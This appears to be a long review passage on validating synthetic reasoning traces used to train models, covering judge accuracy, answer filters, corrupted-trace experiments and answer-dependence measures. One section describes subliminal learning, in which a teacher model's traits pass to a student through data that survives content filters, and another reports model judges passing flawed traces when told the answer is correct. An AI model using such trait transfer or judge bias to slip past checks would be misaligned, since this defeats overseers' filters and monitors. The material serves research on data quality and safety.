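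The annotators agreed more often on more definite questions. Pairs of them agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% on whether the trace contained an error, but only 43% on the exact step of the first error. The largest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, in which an idea is tried and then abandoned. The monologue prompt is meant to produce this style, so readers of those traces would need a rule for distinguishing abandoned ideas from errors.

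Eighteen traces is a small sample, and perhaps almost all of them really were coherent. But in the main study, 107 of the 237 traces contained at least one error. A score that hardly varies can't help separate those traces from the rest.

### How often people miss errors

The 60% detection rate in the calculation above was an assumption, and real rates depend on the reader and the material. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave 50 people GPT-5 traces that averaged about four steps. Some were correct, and the researchers had planted one error in each of the others. The traces came in six formats, including plain step-by-step text, a plan followed by its execution, and a list of subproblems solved in order.

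Participants identified the faulty step in 95.5% of flawed traces written as plain step-by-step text, but in only 57.1% of those with a plan and 52.2% of those built on a reusable template. They also reported errors in correct traces, at rates ranging from 7.7% for plain text to 20.8% for traces split into subproblems. The plan format was the most common overall favourite.

Each participant judged each format once, so each of these rates is based on fewer than 50 judgements. The false-alarm rates differ by only a handful of answers, which is too few to rank the formats. The error-detection rates differ much more, even though the problems were easy and the traces short. The traces in ThinkPatterns-21k are far longer, and four of the five kinds have an imposed structure, so a detection rate of 95% would be an optimistic guess for their readers.

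Careful human checking is possible but slow. For *Hard2Verify*, a test of how well models find mistakes in olympiad-level proofs, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade 1,860 steps in 200 model-written solutions. Three rounds of review followed, and the whole effort took over 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution. The researchers also spot-checked the grades as they came in. Their spot check supplemented a full reading of every solution, whereas the one for ThinkPatterns-21k was the only human reading.

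### How often model judges miss errors

Developers with 105,000 traces may prefer to have a model read them. ProcessBench (2024), an early test, measured how well models could find the first error in solutions to mathematics problems. Some did well, but mostly on problems with a single short answer. Pandit and colleagues found that one model specialised for grading steps dropped from 78.3 to 37.3 on the same task when given harder proofs.

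He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, tested how well models find errors in longer traces. Their benchmark, DeltaBench, has 1,236 traces from reasoning models, averaging 4,418 tokens, and annotators marked the faulty sections in each. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, found 57% of the faulty sections, but only 37% of the sections it reported were faulty. The models were best at finding calculation errors and generally worst at recognising a wrong strategy.

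Newer models are much better judges, but they still miss errors. In the table below, the first four rows come from Pandit and colleagues, whose judges graded individual proof steps. The last four come from Yeadon and colleagues, whose judges decided whether a whole physics trace contained an error, without seeing the correct answer.

| Judge | Material | Errors caught | Sound material passed |
|---|---|---|---|
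| GPT-5 | Proof steps | 78.7% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Proof steps | 43.7% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | Proof steps | 36.0% | 91.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Proof steps | 14.1% | 98.2% |
| Fable 5 | Physics traces | 72.6% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Physics traces | 76.9% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Physics traces | 67.6% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Physics traces | 97.2% | 7.8% |

The second column of percentages is essential because DeepSeek V4 Flash caught nearly every faulty trace by rejecting nearly every trace. On the proofs, weak judges instead accepted almost everything. Qwen3-32B was lenient with proof steps and harsh with physics traces, so a developer can't assume that a judge's error rate on one task will hold on another.

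Finding the first error in a reasoning trace is harder than flagging the trace as faulty. The eight judges in the physics study flagged 62% of the faulty traces on average, but they both flagged a faulty trace and named the right first error only 26% of the time.

Pandit and colleagues also examined errors that one of the better open models missed when judging the proofs. In one, a solution stated a general claim but proved it for only a single input, and the judge accepted the step without mentioning the gap. In another, a proof by cases omitted a case. Both passages have the form of an argument but leave out a necessary part.

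Longer reasoning improved a judge's results. The score of gpt-oss-120b rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. A majority vote over several quick judgements by the smaller gpt-oss-20b made no meaningful difference. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) instead combines the verdicts of different models, and tests this on both *Hard2Verify* and DeltaBench.

### What sways a judge

Longer traces are harder to judge. He et al. found that judges did worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on traces of 1,000 to 3,000. The traces in ThinkPatterns-21k are at the short end of this range, but those from models trained to reason at length are often longer. The models in He et al.'s experiment are old, so the size of the decline may have changed.

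Evidence about fluency is less direct. Lim and colleagues kept the problem and the correct answer the same but changed the format, which also changed the wording and the amount of detail. Their results show that presentation can affect what people notice, but they don't separate the effect of smooth prose from the effects of the other changes.

Model judges are much less likely to flag an error in a trace when its conclusion matches the answer they expect. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven judges 82 physics traces that each contained an error and ended in a wrong answer, and told them that the wrong answer was known to be correct. The share of traces flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when the judges were given the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they were given no answer. In 177 cases, a judge given no answer had identified the exact first error. In 98 of those cases,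 the judge passed the trace when told that its conclusion was correct.

The prompt in that experiment was deliberately false. The researchers also told the judges the true answer and warned them that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning. This helped greatly when the trace ended in a wrong answer. When the trace reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the detection rate fell by 8 points (95% interval for the change, −20 to +3). This result is imprecise because there were only 24 such traces, and in most of them the error didn't affect the main argument.

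Still, these cases are the closest to answer-guided traces. An annotator model writes the trace to reach a given response, so it will usually end where the reader expects. A reader who trusts the response then sees no mismatch that would prompt a closer look at the steps. The experiment tested models, and people may be less easily swayed, but a spot check that shows readers the response should allow for this effect.

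In *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-R1 graded individual steps after being given the true answer. Its verdicts matched human labels on 95% of steps in a mathematics dataset and about 90% of 1,000 steps from other tasks. But accuracy can overstate how well a judge catches errors when most steps are correct. If nine steps in ten are correct, a judge that passes everything is right 90% of the time and catches no errors.

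### What a coherence check is good for

A spot check is a quick and effective way to find gross failures, such as a trace that repeats itself until it reaches the length limit, drifts onto another subject, omits a closing tag, or argues for a different response from the one that follows. An ordinary reader can recognise these in seconds, so the check should catch nearly every one in the sample. They tend to come from a fault in the prompt or the software, which makes them common when they occur at all. If 5% of traces had such a failure, a random sample of 100 would include at least one 99.4% of the time.

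The same sample would probably miss a rare failure. A fault in one out of every 1,000 traces would affect about 105 traces in ThinkPatterns-21k, but the sample would have less than a 10% chance of including one of them. A program can search the whole dataset for missing tags or repeated text, so human readers are most useful for finding failures that are common but hard to describe in code.

A pass is weak evidence that a trace is free of subtler faults. GPT-4o was instructed to write natural, connected thinking that leads to the given response, and the annotators then looked for connected thinking. A pass is evidence that a trace is sound only to the extent that flawed traces are less likely to pass. Suppose half of all traces have a hidden flaw, such as a key number taken from the response, and that 98% of sound traces and 95% of flawed ones read as coherent. After a trace passes, the probability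 that it is sound rises only from 50% to 50.8%. Reading more traces doesn't change this, because each pass gives almost no information about the flaw.

A model may not follow an instruction to be coherent, so someone has to check its output. The self-ask prompt includes an instruction to avoid the word "I", yet GPT-4o wrote "I think" in the learner's first answer in the safari dialogue. A model that ignores one instruction might also ignore the one about coherence. A spot check can establish that the prompt rarely produced incoherent traces.

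The evidence is poor for the stronger version of the reply, that coherence is also a sign of deeper quality because a bad argument is hard to write smoothly. In the physics pilot, the coherence score hardly varied, while annotators could still disagree over where an error was. When Pandit and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for orderly, stepwise proofs, more than half of its steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. These models were solving hard problems without being given the answer, so their error rates don't carry over to traces written for everyday instructions. The results still show that a model can produce an argument that looks careful much more reliably than one that is sound.

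Coherence can even be a misleading sign of quality. He et al. found that about 68% of the reflections in their long forward traces were useless and 27% of the sections were redundant, though these figures may overstate the problem because they had chosen traces likely to contain errors. A solver without the answer can wander, whereas an annotator model that has the answer can write a direct route to it. A reader who rewards tidiness might prefer the annotator's trace for its directness, which is also what makes it doubtful as training material.

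A simple experiment could test the reply. Developers could give the annotator model wrong responses to some instructions, ask for traces in the usual way, and mix those traces into the sample without telling the readers. If the readers rejected most of them, their verdict on the other traces would be informative. If the readers passed them at the usual rate, the check would measure only how well the model writes.

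### What a dataset paper would have to report

An informative report starts with the number of traces read, how the developers chose them, and the results for each kind of trace. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, provides much of this in a few sentences. Its makers randomly selected 1,000 items, had people relabel them, and reported a kappa of 0.84 between the new labels and the benchmark's. The annotators also had to copy out the text that supported their safety judgements, so another person could check those judgements.

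The way traces are selected can limit what a check establishes, even when the labelling is careful. *GRACE* (2026) tests whether reasoning stays faithful to a source text. Two pairs of trained annotators labelled all 2,044 steps in 437 traces, with the members of each pair working independently. The researchers had chosen traces on which model judges disagreed. This makes the sample a demanding test of judges, but its error rate would not be an estimate for the whole dataset.

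Readers also need written criteria, and the report should state what they were shown. If they see only the instruction and the trace, they can't notice that the response lists seven destinations the trace never mentions. Seeing the response lets them notice this, but may make them less critical of the steps that lead to it. Having one group read each trace with the response and another without it would show how much seeing the response affects their judgments.

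The results should include the full table of verdicts, the reasons for each rejection, and what the developers did next. Suppose readers reject 3 traces out of 100. Deleting those three would still leave about 3% of the other 104,900 traces flawed, or some 3,100. If the developers correct the prompt and generate the traces again, they need to check a new sample, because the old one came from the previous dataset.

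Finally, the developers should measure the readers' detection rate by planting known flaws among the traces, as Lim and colleagues did. The flaws should include a false step, a missing case and an unexplained number, as well as the obvious failures. The measured rates, one for each kind of flaw, would replace the assumed 60% in the calculation. Far more detailed annotation, on traces about three times as long, cost He and colleagues about $15 per trace. At that price, reading 100 traces of each of the five kinds would cost $7,500, before adding the planted examples and second readers.

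## Correct answers and valid steps as filters

Carefully reading 500 traces costs thousands of dollars, but a program can compare the last line of every trace with an answer key for almost nothing. Checks like this are common in building maths and coding datasets. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept a maths trace only if its final answer matched the known one, and a coding trace only if its program ran correctly. For an early dataset of 114,000 questions in *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) matched maths answers in the same way and checked code with unit tests, which compare a program's output with the expected output for chosen inputs.

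### What a right answer reveals

As with a coherence check, a pass is informative only if unsound traces are less likely to pass than sound ones. If a share $a$ of sound traces and a share $b$ of unsound ones reach the correct answer, passing multiplies the odds that a trace is sound by $a/b$. The pen problem has four possible answers, so a model that guesses will be right a quarter of the time. If sound reasoning always reaches the correct answer, the ratio is 4, and a trace that had a 50% chance of being sound before the check has an 80% chance after passing it. On a yes-or-no question, the ratio would be only 2.

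An annotator model that has seen the answer "2 packs of 6" will give it whether it reasons or guesses. Both shares are then close to 1, and so is their ratio. The filter removes almost no traces, and those it does remove mostly broke off early or ignored the prompt. *STaR* applied this filter to its hinted traces, and the one that argued for an airport but concluded "train station" would pass. By contrast, when GPT-4o wrote long traces without seeing the answer, Chae and colleagues' filter rejected 24% of them.

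Lin, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Weak2Wise*, use a different test for answer-guided traces. They start with questions that the student gets wrong, show strong models the question and answer, and ask for reasoning in titled steps. They then hide the final step, cut off the end of every other step, and give the student what is left as a hint. With $n$ levels of cutting, level $i$ removes the last $i/n$ of each step. The result $s^{(i)}$ is 1 if the student now answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. One part of the score is the plain average,

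$$s_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} s^{(i)},$$

and the other part gives more weight to successes after heavier cuts. The trace with the highest combined score goes into the training set.

Because the student had failed without help, a success suggests that the hint contributed something, possibly the answer itself. Because of this risk, Lin and colleagues score the titled steps instead of the strong model's raw thinking, where the answer may appear midway. But a titled step can also give the answer away early. For example, if a step reads "Try 2 packs of 6. They hold 12 pens, which leaves 12", cutting off its second half still leaves the 2. The student also trains on the raw thinking, which Lin and colleagues don't score directly.

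### Checking the steps

A stricter filter checks the steps as well as the answer. Recomputing the arithmetic is exact and takes little compute, but it covers only the calculations. The pen trace that wrongly assumed equal numbers of each pack would pass, because its two calculations are right and the error is in the sentence between them. Running code tests the program in the response on inputs the developers chose, but does not check the reasoning before it. A model judge can assess any kind of step, but it misses errors at the rates given earlier.

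A whole trace can be checked exactly when its steps follow a formal procedure. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, built such a checker for mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Their traces record a run of A\*, a standard algorithm for finding a shortest path. A\* keeps a list of cells it has reached but not yet finished processing. It always processes the cell with the lowest $g + h$ next, where $g$ is the number of moves from the start and $h$ is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. Each entry in the trace either adds a cell to the list or marks one as finished, and gives the cell's $g$ and $h$.

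The checker replays these entries in order. It rejects a trace that enters a wall, adds a cell that isn't next to the one just closed, or closes a cell that was never on the list. It also rejects a trace that leads to a different path from the one in the response. The check requires no judgment, but it needs a single known procedure. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, point out that many maths and coding problems have no such step-by-step procedure to check against.

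Most of these filters don't work on open-ended responses, which have no answer key and usually no code to run. A checker could look up whether Etosha is in Namibia, but not whether it "deserves a spot" on a list of the best safari parks. When a plan for a story includes the thought that the hero never wanted the throne, that thought is a decision about the story, and there is no fact yet to check it against. This leaves human readers and model judges to check much of a dataset such as ThinkPatterns-21k.

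### What filtering buys

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build a reasoning dataset, and published a revised account as *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (2026). In each experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of forward traces and averaged its scores on eight maths, coding and science benchmarks. To compare filters, they had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 traces with their answers, applied a filter, and trained the student on 31,600 of those that passed. One baseline used a random half of the traces, and another used all 63,200, twice as much data.

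| Traces kept | Code questions | Maths questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 42.2 | 41.9 | 38.3 |
| A random half | 39.8 | 41.6 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini judges the answer correct | 40.7 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| Answer agrees with the majority | 41.3 | 41.0 | 35.7 |
| Longest | 41.0 | 40.5 | 37.5 |
| Shortest | 42.0 | 41.1 | 36.2 |
| Reads more like R1 than GPT-4o-mini | 42.3 | 40.7 | 36.8 |

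The standard errors are mostly 0.4 or 0.5. On maths questions, every filter did worse than random selection. On code questions, most filters did better than random selection, and the best, a simple text classifier, beat it by 2.5 points, which is too much to attribute to noise. But it only matched the student trained on all the traces. Guha and colleagues therefore dropped answer filtering, which makes sense for developers who have already paid for the traces and can train on them all. For developers who can train on only half, the code results give some reason to filter.

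Neither of the two correctness filters in this table used an answer key. One used GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak judge, and the other used agreement among R1's attempts. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about filtering against known answers.

Other choices made much more difference. For maths, picking the questions to which GPT-4.1-mini wrote the longest answers gave an average of 41.9, compared with 35.2 for random questions. The number of traces per question mattered less. The researchers kept the dataset the same size, so using 16 traces per question left only about 2,000 different questions. With 1, 4 and 16 traces per question, the average was 39.8, 41.2 and 41.3 on code, and 35.0, 35.8 and 36.2 on science. On maths, a single trace did best, with 41.7 against 39.2 for 4 traces and 40.1 for 16. In Fine-tune-CoT, where 64 traces per question helped so much, the set of questions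 stayed the same and the extra traces made the dataset larger.

The choice of strong model had the largest effect of the three. Students trained on traces from QwQ-32B averaged 44.2 on both code and maths questions. Those trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 42.3 and 41.6, and those trained on traces from Phi-4-reasoning-plus averaged only 29.0 and 30.6. (An appendix gives lower figures for R1, which would widen its gap to QwQ.) Yet R1 itself outscores QwQ on several of the benchmarks, by 23 points on one set of science and maths exam problems, which suggests that the correctness of the traces is not what matters most.

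The final dataset had 1.2 million examples, with 16 traces per question from QwQ and no answer filter. The 7B student trained on it averaged 55.3 on twelve benchmarks, compared with 42.9 for DeepSeek's 7B student, which was trained on R1's traces.

### Training on damaged traces

Deliberately damaging valid steps is a more direct way to find out what they contribute. Li and colleagues took 4,618 traces by QwQ-32B-Preview that ended in correct answers to maths problems, altered them in various ways, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. They averaged each trained model's scores over four maths benchmarks.

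| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the student before training) | 54.2 |
| Intact, with right answers | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Half of the digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of the digits replaced | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced | 2.7 |
| Sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| A third of the steps shuffled | 62.3 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
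| All steps deleted, solution kept | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced by steps from other traces | 44.5 |

Traces that all failed an answer check gave three-quarters of the benefit of traces that all passed. The remaining gap is uncertain because most of it comes from AIME 2024, a 30-problem contest where the two student models differed by three problems. Traces with wrong answers can also contain valid steps, since a long trace may go wrong only near its end.

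The result for digits makes sense because the right digit can remain by far the most common in its place even when most digits are randomized. If a share $q$ of digits is replaced with random ones, the right digit still appears with probability $1 - q + q/10$, and each wrong digit with probability $q/10$. At $q = 0.7$ these are 0.37 and 0.07, so a student that writes the likeliest digit can still calculate correctly. At $q = 1$ every digit has a probability of 0.1 and there is nothing left to learn, which fits the collapse to 2.7. Training can average out random errors like these, but an annotator model's errors are unlikely to be random. If it repeatedly opens traces with a number taken from the response, the student can learn that pattern.

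Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its steps hardly does. The heaviest structural damage did more harm than anything except replacing every digit, but shuffling a third of the steps did no more harm than corrupting 70% of the digits. The student trained on fully shuffled traces began over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. This is the best evidence that a coherence check tests for something students need. Any attentive reader would reject a fully shuffled trace, but annotator models seldom write anything that disordered, so the result doesn't help to choose among traces that already read well.

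In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam and colleagues went further and tested traces unrelated to the problem. They trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models saw only the solutions, some also saw each maze's own A\* trace, and some saw the A\* trace of a different maze instead. The swapped traces contained no search errors, and each maze still came with its correct solution.

On new mazes of the kind used in training, students solved 10.0% when trained on solutions only, 79.9% when trained with proper traces and 83.3% when trained with swapped ones. For a second kind of maze, which can contain loops, students solved 56.2% with proper traces and 89.1% with swapped ones. Students trained on swapped traces also did better on most kinds of maze absent from training. On one cave-like kind, the students trained on the second kind of maze solved 62.1% with proper traces and 95.4%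 with swapped ones. None of the correct solutions from students trained on swapped traces came with a valid trace.

Students trained only on valid traces also produced correct solutions with invalid traces. In a smaller experiment with mazes harder than those in training, 51.8% of correct solutions followed a valid trace. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions raised the share of mazes solved from the 56.2% above to 89.1%, but the share of those solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

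As the share of swapped traces in the mix grew, accuracy first fell, then recovered to its starting level or above. Valmeekam and colleagues take this to mean that consistency matters more than correctness. Perhaps a student model can learn to disregard traces that are always irrelevant, but not traces that are only sometimes irrelevant. If so, a filter that removes only some of the bad traces might not help in proportion to the number it removes.

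These student models were trained only on mazes. Bhambri and colleagues, from the same research group, used pretrained models and questions in ordinary language. Each trace gives the type of question and the facts from the accompanying text that answer it. For the incorrect version, they made the type and facts wrong but kept the right answer. The datasets are CoTemp, with questions about what else was true at the time of an event; MARCO, with real search queries; and bAbI, with simple puzzles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

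| Dataset | Student | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

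Correct traces beat incorrect ones in four of the seven rows. They beat having no trace in only two, one of them by 0.3 points. This result is weaker than the one from the mazes, because incorrect traces did hurt performance in several rows. The traces may also not have been corrupted as cleanly as intended. On MARCO, students trained on wrong facts picked out the right facts more often than students trained on right ones (52.5% against 40.6% for Qwen), which is hard to explain if the data and the measure both worked as described.

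The same study asked 100 people to rate traces, with 25 people for each of four types. Each person rated only five examples from one dataset. On questions such as whether each step was easy to follow, the short correct traces scored between about 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5, while DeepSeek-R1's long traces scored between 3.3 and 3.5. Yet R1's traces produced the most accurate student in all but one of the models tested, and the short correct traces produced the least accurate.

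The content of a trace sometimes matters. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) looked at tasks such as multiplying long numbers, where each intermediate result feeds into the next. Removing everything from the traces except numbers and symbols made little difference. The paper concludes that a trace mainly stores intermediate results, in which case a wrong result should do harm. Together, though, these experiments make a student's accuracy weak evidence that its training traces were valid, and step validity a weak predictor of what a student will gain, because students also did well after training on wrong or irrelevant traces. Filtering for valid steps is still worthwhile if people will read the traces or if the student's own reasoning has to be right.

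### Traits that pass the filters

These filters all examine a trace's content. In subliminal learning, a student picks up a trait of the model that wrote its training data, even though the data seems unrelated to that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025, and their study appeared in *Nature* in 2026. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers tell a model that it loves owls and have it continue sequences of numbers. They remove any output that refers to owls and fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. If the effect occurs, the copy names owls as its favourite animal more often than it did before fine-tuning.

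In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, numbers were the main carrier of traits, but traits also passed through filtered code and reasoning traces, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). The survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that removing examples by their meaning is not enough to keep a malicious trait out of the student.

According to the survey, the effect did not appear when the teacher and the student came from different base models. It therefore probably did not occur with ThinkPatterns-21k, where GPT-4o wrote the traces and the students were Qwen models. *STaR* differs because its teacher and student are versions of the same model.

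Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it in open models using number sequences. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In one experiment, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals before training. After training on numbers from a copy that favoured wolves, it did so in 50.4% at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the parameters. It also mostly disappeared when they removed the standard opening instructions that the model had seen in training, with the 50.4% falling to 12.9%.

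These results leave the question open for reasoning traces, which Nief and colleagues did not test. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. But *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) notes that number sequences gave the strongest effect in the original study, so traces may carry traits less well.

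Developers who want to rule the problem out have to test the student, since the traces can look clean. The reproduction study compares its student with a second one trained on data from the same model without the planted trait. This works for traits the developers have thought of, but *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a trait in the teacher can also shift the student towards different traits, which a test for the original one would miss.

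## How far a trace depends on having seen the answer

The pen trace that opens with "Try 2 packs of 6" would pass checks of its coherence, its answer and each of its steps, even though the annotator model took the 2 from the response. To find this kind of fault, developers have to compare what the annotator could see with what the student will see.

### What the annotator has and the student lacks

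As before, $x$ is the instruction, $c$ is the trace and $y$ is the response. An annotator that sees the response draws its trace from $P(c \mid x, y)$, but the student later has to draw its own from $P(c \mid x)$. A token that is easy to predict when the response is given can therefore be hard for the student to predict without it.

In the pen problem, seeing the answer makes only one token easier to predict, the number after "Try". A solver who has read only the question could continue with 1, 2, 3 or 4. If these look equally likely, the uncertainty is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. A solver who forgot that there are packs of both sizes would also consider 0 and 5, which raises it to $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6 bits. For a solver who has seen the answer, the uncertainty is zero. The rest of the trace follows from the question and the words already written, so the student could continue it as well as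 the annotator. In the trace about swaps, even the 2 follows from earlier words.

Showing a model the answer doesn't have to create a mismatch. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(c \mid x, y) = \frac{P(c \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, c)}{P(y \mid x)}.$$

If an annotator followed this formula exactly, showing it the answer would have the same effect as sampling many traces from it without the answer and keeping those that reach $y$, as the filter in Fine-tune-CoT does. Some of the kept traces would reach $y$ by luck, but the annotator might have written any of them from the question alone. Prompting an annotator doesn't ensure that it follows the formula. When a developer asks it to explain a given response, it can write traces that it would almost never write from the question alone.

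The mismatch can also be negligible. In one of the worked examples that Zelikman and colleagues put in their prompt for hinted traces, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the answer marked correct is "grocery cart". The reasoning in the trace is that the answer should be the place where grocery items go before checking out. A model that hadn't seen the answer could easily have written that.

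### Three measures of answer dependence

Peng and colleagues call a trace's dependence on the answer "anchoring", and they devised three measures of it. They published a preprint in February 2026. In the revised version, published later that year at ICML, a machine learning conference, they replaced one measure and adjusted the other two.

Word overlap is the simplest. The preprint defines it as

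$$A_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(c, y)}{|y|},$$

where $\mathrm{LCS}(c, y)$ is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and $|y|$ is the length of the response. The revised version discounts words that the question already contains. An annotator can lower this score just by paraphrasing.

The entropy gap compares two predictions of the trace's next token, one made with the answer in view and one without it. Entropy, written $H$, is the uncertainty of a prediction. The measure averages the difference over the trace:

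$$A_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{t}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, c_{<t})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y, c_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

A score of zero means seeing the answer made the next token no easier to predict, on average. Computing the gap at every token takes a lot of compute, so Peng and colleagues sample it 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the way through the trace.

Answer predictability works in the other direction. It is the share of the response's surprisal (its unexpectedness to a model that has read only the question) that the trace removes:

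$$A_{\text{prob}} = \frac{\ell(y \mid x, c) - \ell(y \mid x)}{-\ell(y \mid x)}, \qquad \ell(y \mid \cdot) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log_2 P(y \mid \cdot).$$

A trace scores 0 if it leaves the response as surprising as before, and 1 if it makes the response certain. Negative values count as 0.

None of these measures would separate the two pen traces. Both traces end with the full response, so both have complete word overlap and make the answer fully predictable. The entropy gap does show up at the 2 in "Try 2", but a gap of 2 bits at one token averages to 0.05 bits over a trace of about 40 tokens. The 2 also comes before the 10% mark, so none of the five sampled positions would include it. The measures are more informative when averaged over many traces of long responses, which is how Peng and colleagues use them.

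The entropy gap also misses disagreements between two confident models. Suppose a model without the answer would confidently write "Try 1", and a model with the answer would confidently write "Try 2". Both predictions have almost no entropy, so the gap is close to zero. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, would detect the disagreement. Peng and colleagues report KL divergence as a supplementary figure.

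### Telling the annotator to keep the answer out

One remedy is to tell the annotator not to use the answer it has been shown. Peng and colleagues tested this on questions from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. Qwen3-Max, a large model, produced the responses by drafting, scoring and combining its own answers over several rounds. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a much smaller model, then wrote a trace for each response under different prompts.

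The plain prompt asks for a detailed explanation of how the solution came about. The suppression prompt also says three times that the explanation must not state or hint at anything in the solution. A harsher version forbids any sign of having "peeked at the Solution" and threatens punishment "by the Almighty Ruler". The last row of the table below covers a different method, described later, that uses an outline of the reasoning.

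| Prompt | Word overlap (scaled) | Entropy gap (scaled) | Answer surprisal removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 41.9 | 47.5 | 5.8% |
| Suppression | 40.2 | 52.5 | 5.6% |
| Suppression with threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 5.5% |
| Skeleton | 30.3 | 33.3 | 4.6% |

On the scaled measures, 0 is the level of traces the model wrote without the answer, and 50 is set by the median of the four methods. Suppression lowered word overlap slightly but raised the entropy gap by about 5 points (from 0.315 to 0.347 before scaling, an increase of about 10%). A developer who checked only for copied words would have concluded that the instruction helped a little.

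However, answer predictability also fell slightly. In the preprint, the threatening prompt raised the predictability score from 37.0 to 44.4, and the paper presented this as proof that suppression makes the hidden dependence worse. When Peng and colleagues recalibrated the older scores against traces written without the answer, the score instead fell from 17.4 to 16.2. The entropy gap is now the main evidence against suppression.

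That case is also weaker on a second model. With Qwen3-8B, the scaled entropy gap was 49.6 for the plain prompt, 50.8 for suppression and 50.4 with the threat. The word-overlap scores are identical to those in the table, which suggests that the larger model rescored the same traces. If so, the size of the effect depends heavily on which model scores the traces.

Besides adding the prohibition, both suppression prompts omit the plain prompt's requests for steps that show "logical connections" and for reasoning that runs from the question to the solution. Some of the difference in the entropy gap could come from that omission.

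### The white bear explanation

Peng and colleagues explain the rise with the psychologist Daniel Wegner's ironic process theory. According to the theory, people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one because they have to keep checking whether they are. By analogy, an annotator told to hide the answer would have to keep the answer active to check each new word against it, and so would depend on it more.

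The revised paper calls this interpretation a hypothesis. If it is correct, then under suppression the annotator's attention (the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text) should go more to the answer as it writes, and the answer should be easier to read from the annotator's internal activity. Peng and colleagues leave testing both predictions to future work.

Two other studies have tested whether telling a language model not to mention something makes it more likely to do so. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, gave nine open models 5,000 templated prompts of the form "do not mention X", followed by varying amounts of other text, and measured how probable X then became. X was usually more probable soon after the instruction, especially when the text in between was on a related topic. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two largest models, showed little or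 no such effect. But the comparison prompts left out the whole instruction, including the word X, so the rise could come from the models having just read the word rather than from being told not to mention it.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) made the missing comparison in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, using prompts that told a model to include a concept, told it to avoid the concept, or didn't refer to it. They then trained simple classifiers to detect the concept in the model's internal activity. A forbidden concept was much easier to detect than one the prompt never raised, but generally harder to detect than one the model had to include. Average attention to the concept was also slightly lower when it was forbidden, although a few attention heads (the separate units that compute attention) showed the opposite.

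In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the prompt contains the response whether or not the annotator has to hide it. The relevant comparison is therefore between mentioning something and forbidding it. Ramnauth and Scassellati found no consistent ironic increase from forbidding a concept rather than just mentioning it. But they tested single ideas such as "knife", and hiding a whole response while explaining it is harder.

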